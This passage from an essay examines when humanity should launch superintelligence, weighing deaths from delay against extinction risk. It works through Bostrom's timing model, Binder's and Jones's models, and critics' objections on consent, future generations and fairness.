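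*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* examines a similar argument about a universe so large that it contains infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours. Its answer depends on why we care about our own. People who care about the particular people and institutions on Earth have no reason to worry less about nuclear war or asteroids. People who fear losing something unique are mistaken, because it exists elsewhere too. People who want to increase the total happiness in the universe face a further problem, because nothing can increase an infinite total. The paper suggests that they can still do good by making a finite group of people happier without affecting anyone else.

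The best version of the comforting argument is that our civilization is not unique. A person who mainly wants human art and science to exist somewhere can worry less about a danger that strikes by chance. But this helps little if the danger comes from a law of nature. If a certain collider experiment always destroys the planet, it will also destroy every distant copy of our civilization that tries it.

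## When caution also costs lives

The debate about advanced AI includes a real version of this choice, in which waiting causes the smaller loss. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. A sufficiently capable AI might prevent most of those deaths, but it might also kill everyone.

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the maxipok rule, asks in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die without it. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some opponents of a launch make, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

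### Forty years or 1,400

Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

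(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, so that the average person has 60 left, the limit is 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, the limit is 67%.

Bostrom says his model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy under the given assumptions. He was replying to a reader who, in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, had mistakenly taken the result to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. In the paper, he considers only people who already exist, and he writes that the paper does not by itself support any policy. He told another commenter that he would not endorse this person-affecting view all things considered, but it could be one part of a more plausible view. In 2003 he had shown that even very long delays can be right if future generations count.

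### How long to wait

Safety research may reduce the risk over time, so launching later is also an option. In the model, a person's yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Suppose that launching now carries a risk p, which falls with delay at a steady rate r.

Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about rp. But each person has a chance m₀ of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Those who wait do at least live through the year, which is worth a fraction m₁ of the long life they hope for. The gain and the loss are equal when

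rp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁, or p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Getting there takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

The best delay is longest when progress in reducing the risk is moderate. With a starting risk of 80%, the best delay is 13.8 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 4.6 years if it falls by half each year, because the work is finished sooner. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little.

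Bostrom adds three refinements. The first is to discount later years by 3% a year. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the risk limit for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%. The second is to treat life after a successful launch as twice as good. The third is to give extra years less value the more a person already has, by raising each person's total to the power of 0.74, so that doubling the total makes a life only 1.67 times as good. The table adds these one at a time, with the risk falling by 10% a year.

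| Model | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even in the last row, the launch still carries a risk of between 18% and 21% when it happens.

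### A year's delay, counted in deaths

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. A year's delay could cause at most this many deaths, because even a successful AI would not save every patient at once. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. A single day's delay would have to reduce it by about 2 in 100,000.

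Counting life-years doesn't necessarily change this. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 more years, a person who dies during the delay loses about as much as a person who dies in the extinction. But if success would add only 20 years to each life, a person who dies during the delay loses 20 years, while a person who dies in the extinction loses 60 on average, so the delay has to reduce the risk by only 0.25 points.

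The next table also includes the mild extra weight for large death tolls used earlier, where harm equals the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.1. The last two rows include future lives and use the same break-even formula as before.

| What counts | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 0.76 percentage points |
| The same deaths, with harm d^1.1 | 0.46 points |
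| Life-years, if success adds 20 years per person | 0.25 points |
| Future lives too, with a 20% risk of extinction every century | 0.15 points |
| Future lives too, with Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ | 0.0000006 points |

In the earlier example, a launch has a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting reduces the risk by 2 points, which prevents 164 million expected deaths but allows at most 62 million others. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7.6%, which takes about nine years. The simplest version of Bostrom's timing model gives a wait of eight months here.

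The difference comes from the death rate in his model. A constant 2.5% risk of death each year gives people 40 more years on average, but it also implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people who have 40 years left are very unlikely to die this year, so they can wait. If we put the real death rate of 0.76% into his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, after roughly 11 years. The wait would be somewhat shorter if we accounted for people now alive dying at a higher rate as they age.

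### One person's survival and humanity's

Bostrom's paper cites a simpler timing model that Binder published in 2021. In it, the only aim is for humanity to reach a safe future, so individual deaths do not matter, and waiting is costly only because something else might cause extinction first. If h is the yearly chance of that, the best time to launch is when

p = h/(h + r).

This formula is almost the same, but it uses the chance that humanity dies out from another cause instead of the chance that a person dies. Binder's example uses a yearly risk of 0.1% from other causes. The table compares the results for an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

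| Danger of waiting | Yearly chance | Launch when the AI risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person dies, at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| A person dies, at the real rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity dies out from another cause | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer, yet disagree by decades about when to launch it. Binder concluded from this that a new safety technique could make extinction more likely, because people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than are best for humanity. Suppose a technique reduces the extinction risk from launching from 30% to 15%. A developer who would have waited at 30% may now launch at once, even though waiting would have made the launch much safer.

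### A short pause before deployment

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work. Progress would then slow as the easier problems ran out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on.

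If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause in his full model is 1.3 years. Counting deaths gives the same answer, as the table shows.

| Period | Change in risk | Expected deaths prevented | Most deaths that waiting could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 20% to 13.9% | 497 million | 19 million |
| Next year | 13.9% to 10.5% | 286 million | 62 million |
| Year after that | 10.5% to 9.9% | 43 million | 62 million |

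The first few months of the pause prevent far more deaths than they cause, but continuing it beyond 1.3 years causes more than it prevents. The two methods give different answers for more dangerous systems, however. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause in his model is still 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of 26%. Someone who counts deaths would wait another five years, until the risk had fallen to 20%.

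He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it. The first half is more controversial. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and that safety work will reduce this risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers could skip the ten years, the best plan in his model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 10.5%, compared with 8.3% if they took the full ten years and then paused for the shorter time that is best in that case.

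Counting deaths favors the faster plan, because its extra 2.1 percentage points of extinction risk amount to about 170 million expected deaths, while nine more years without AI could lead to up to 560 million. The slower plan looks better when future generations are counted, unless other dangers would add more than about 2 points to the risk of extinction during those nine years. At Binder's rate of 0.1% a year, they would add only 0.9 points.

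A fixed date is also less useful than a rule that responds to evidence. Bostrom models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and finds that such tests sometimes lengthen the best pause and sometimes shorten it. In one scenario, testing increases the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

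All these figures are based on the assumption that a pause makes AI safer, and he lists many ways it might not. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance more suddenly and dangerously when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks a pause is relatively attractive if a leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

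One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that much of this list describes failed pauses, which are no argument against a successful one. That is true, but a government has to consider the kind of pause it can realistically get. If a one-year pause has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, then, counting only deaths, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 1.5 percentage points when it works.

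### Getting richer and living longer

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when to continue and when to stop using an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause extinction. In one version of his model, the highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the value of life without AI to its value with AI, according to notes on a talk he gave (Markus Academy, 2023). The limit of 97% has the same form, since it is one minus 40/1,400.

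If AI only makes people richer, the highest extinction risk worth accepting can be very low. Under common assumptions about how quickly extra money loses its value, even infinite wealth would improve life by only a limited amount. If that amount were 5%, nobody should accept an extinction risk above about 5%, however fast the economy grew.

Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. In an article published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones said that halving death rates raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on what AI can do for medicine than for the economy.

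Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model by allowing for growth without advanced AI and for a pause to work on safety. Both changes weaken the case for taking high risks, because refusing to deploy a dangerous AI no longer means giving up all the benefits.

### Dying together

In Bostrom's model, a person's thousandth extra year is worth less than the first, but a death is no worse if everyone else dies too. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone gets the same score as one that is certain to kill a random 20% of people, because each person has a 20% chance of dying either way. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, where he says the risk could stand for the expected share of people killed. According to the notes from Markus Academy, a planner in Jones's model who adds up everyone's welfare also treats the two cases alike.

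This is the choice between options A and B with a much higher probability. Giving mild extra weight to large death tolls makes little difference here. If the harm of d deaths is d^1.1, a 20% chance of losing everyone is only 17% worse than losing 20% of people for certain, whereas a one-in-a-million chance was four times as bad as its certain equivalent. The difference for the future is much larger, because a certain loss of 20% leaves about 6.6 billion people who can carry on.

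One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the paper's simple model by imagining a policy that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, so the policy is an improvement under the simple model, although almost everyone would find it appalling. A gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have children. The commenter concluded that people who reject the policy should also reject the gamble, and that the same problem arises in the later models at lower levels of risk.

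In reply, Bostrom repeated that he had not called 97% acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that people who care about equal outcomes may dislike a lottery that leaves some people dead and others with very long lives. The point about equality is weak, since it also favours killing everyone over killing almost everyone. The difference between killing and allowing matters more, but it does not clearly help the developers, who would be launching the system themselves. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who would decide by life expectancy alone. It does not show that every risk is too high, because people accept many policies that will kill a few and save many more.

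### Who should decide?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote in the first comment that most people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom agreed, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside. Leaving that wish out of a decision about extinction ignores one of the main things that existing people care about.

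The commenter habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, so concern for existing people describes politics better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Surveys partly support both of them, since most people consider extinction bad but few find it uniquely bad until someone reminds them of the future.

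The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He also worries that readers will treat the paper as a case for speed, while its author can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Kulveit had the same worry, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

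The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a failed launch. People's interests also differ. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 10 years left should accept any risk up to 67%, while a person with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Launching at a 40% risk would therefore help the first person and harm the second.

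Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. But Buchak's principle about taking risks for other people would give more weight to the cautious. In the comments, Bostrom wrote that an analysis like his can inform whoever makes the decision. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result.

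Other commenters questioned whether success would be so good and whether failure would be no worse than death. One pointed out that life extension might be available only to billionaires. If 3,000 people got 1,400 years each and everyone else got nothing, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000. Another, cousin_it, feared that whoever controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

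Some thought there were safer ways to live longer. The commenter quetzal_rainbow suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-aging medicine would be a reason to launch AI later, but he thought few people would choose cryonics and that progress in anti-aging medicine had been slow.

His paper includes scenarios in which other medical advances let people live just as long without AGI. In the scenario that starts with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. But as another commenter complained, he never estimates how likely such progress is. In the simple model, a 10% chance that everyone would get 1,400 years without superintelligence lowers the limit from 97% to 87%.

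Even a small concern for later generations affects the timing more. One commenter calculated how long people should wait if they would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. For a launch with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Under Bostrom's assumptions, they would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.
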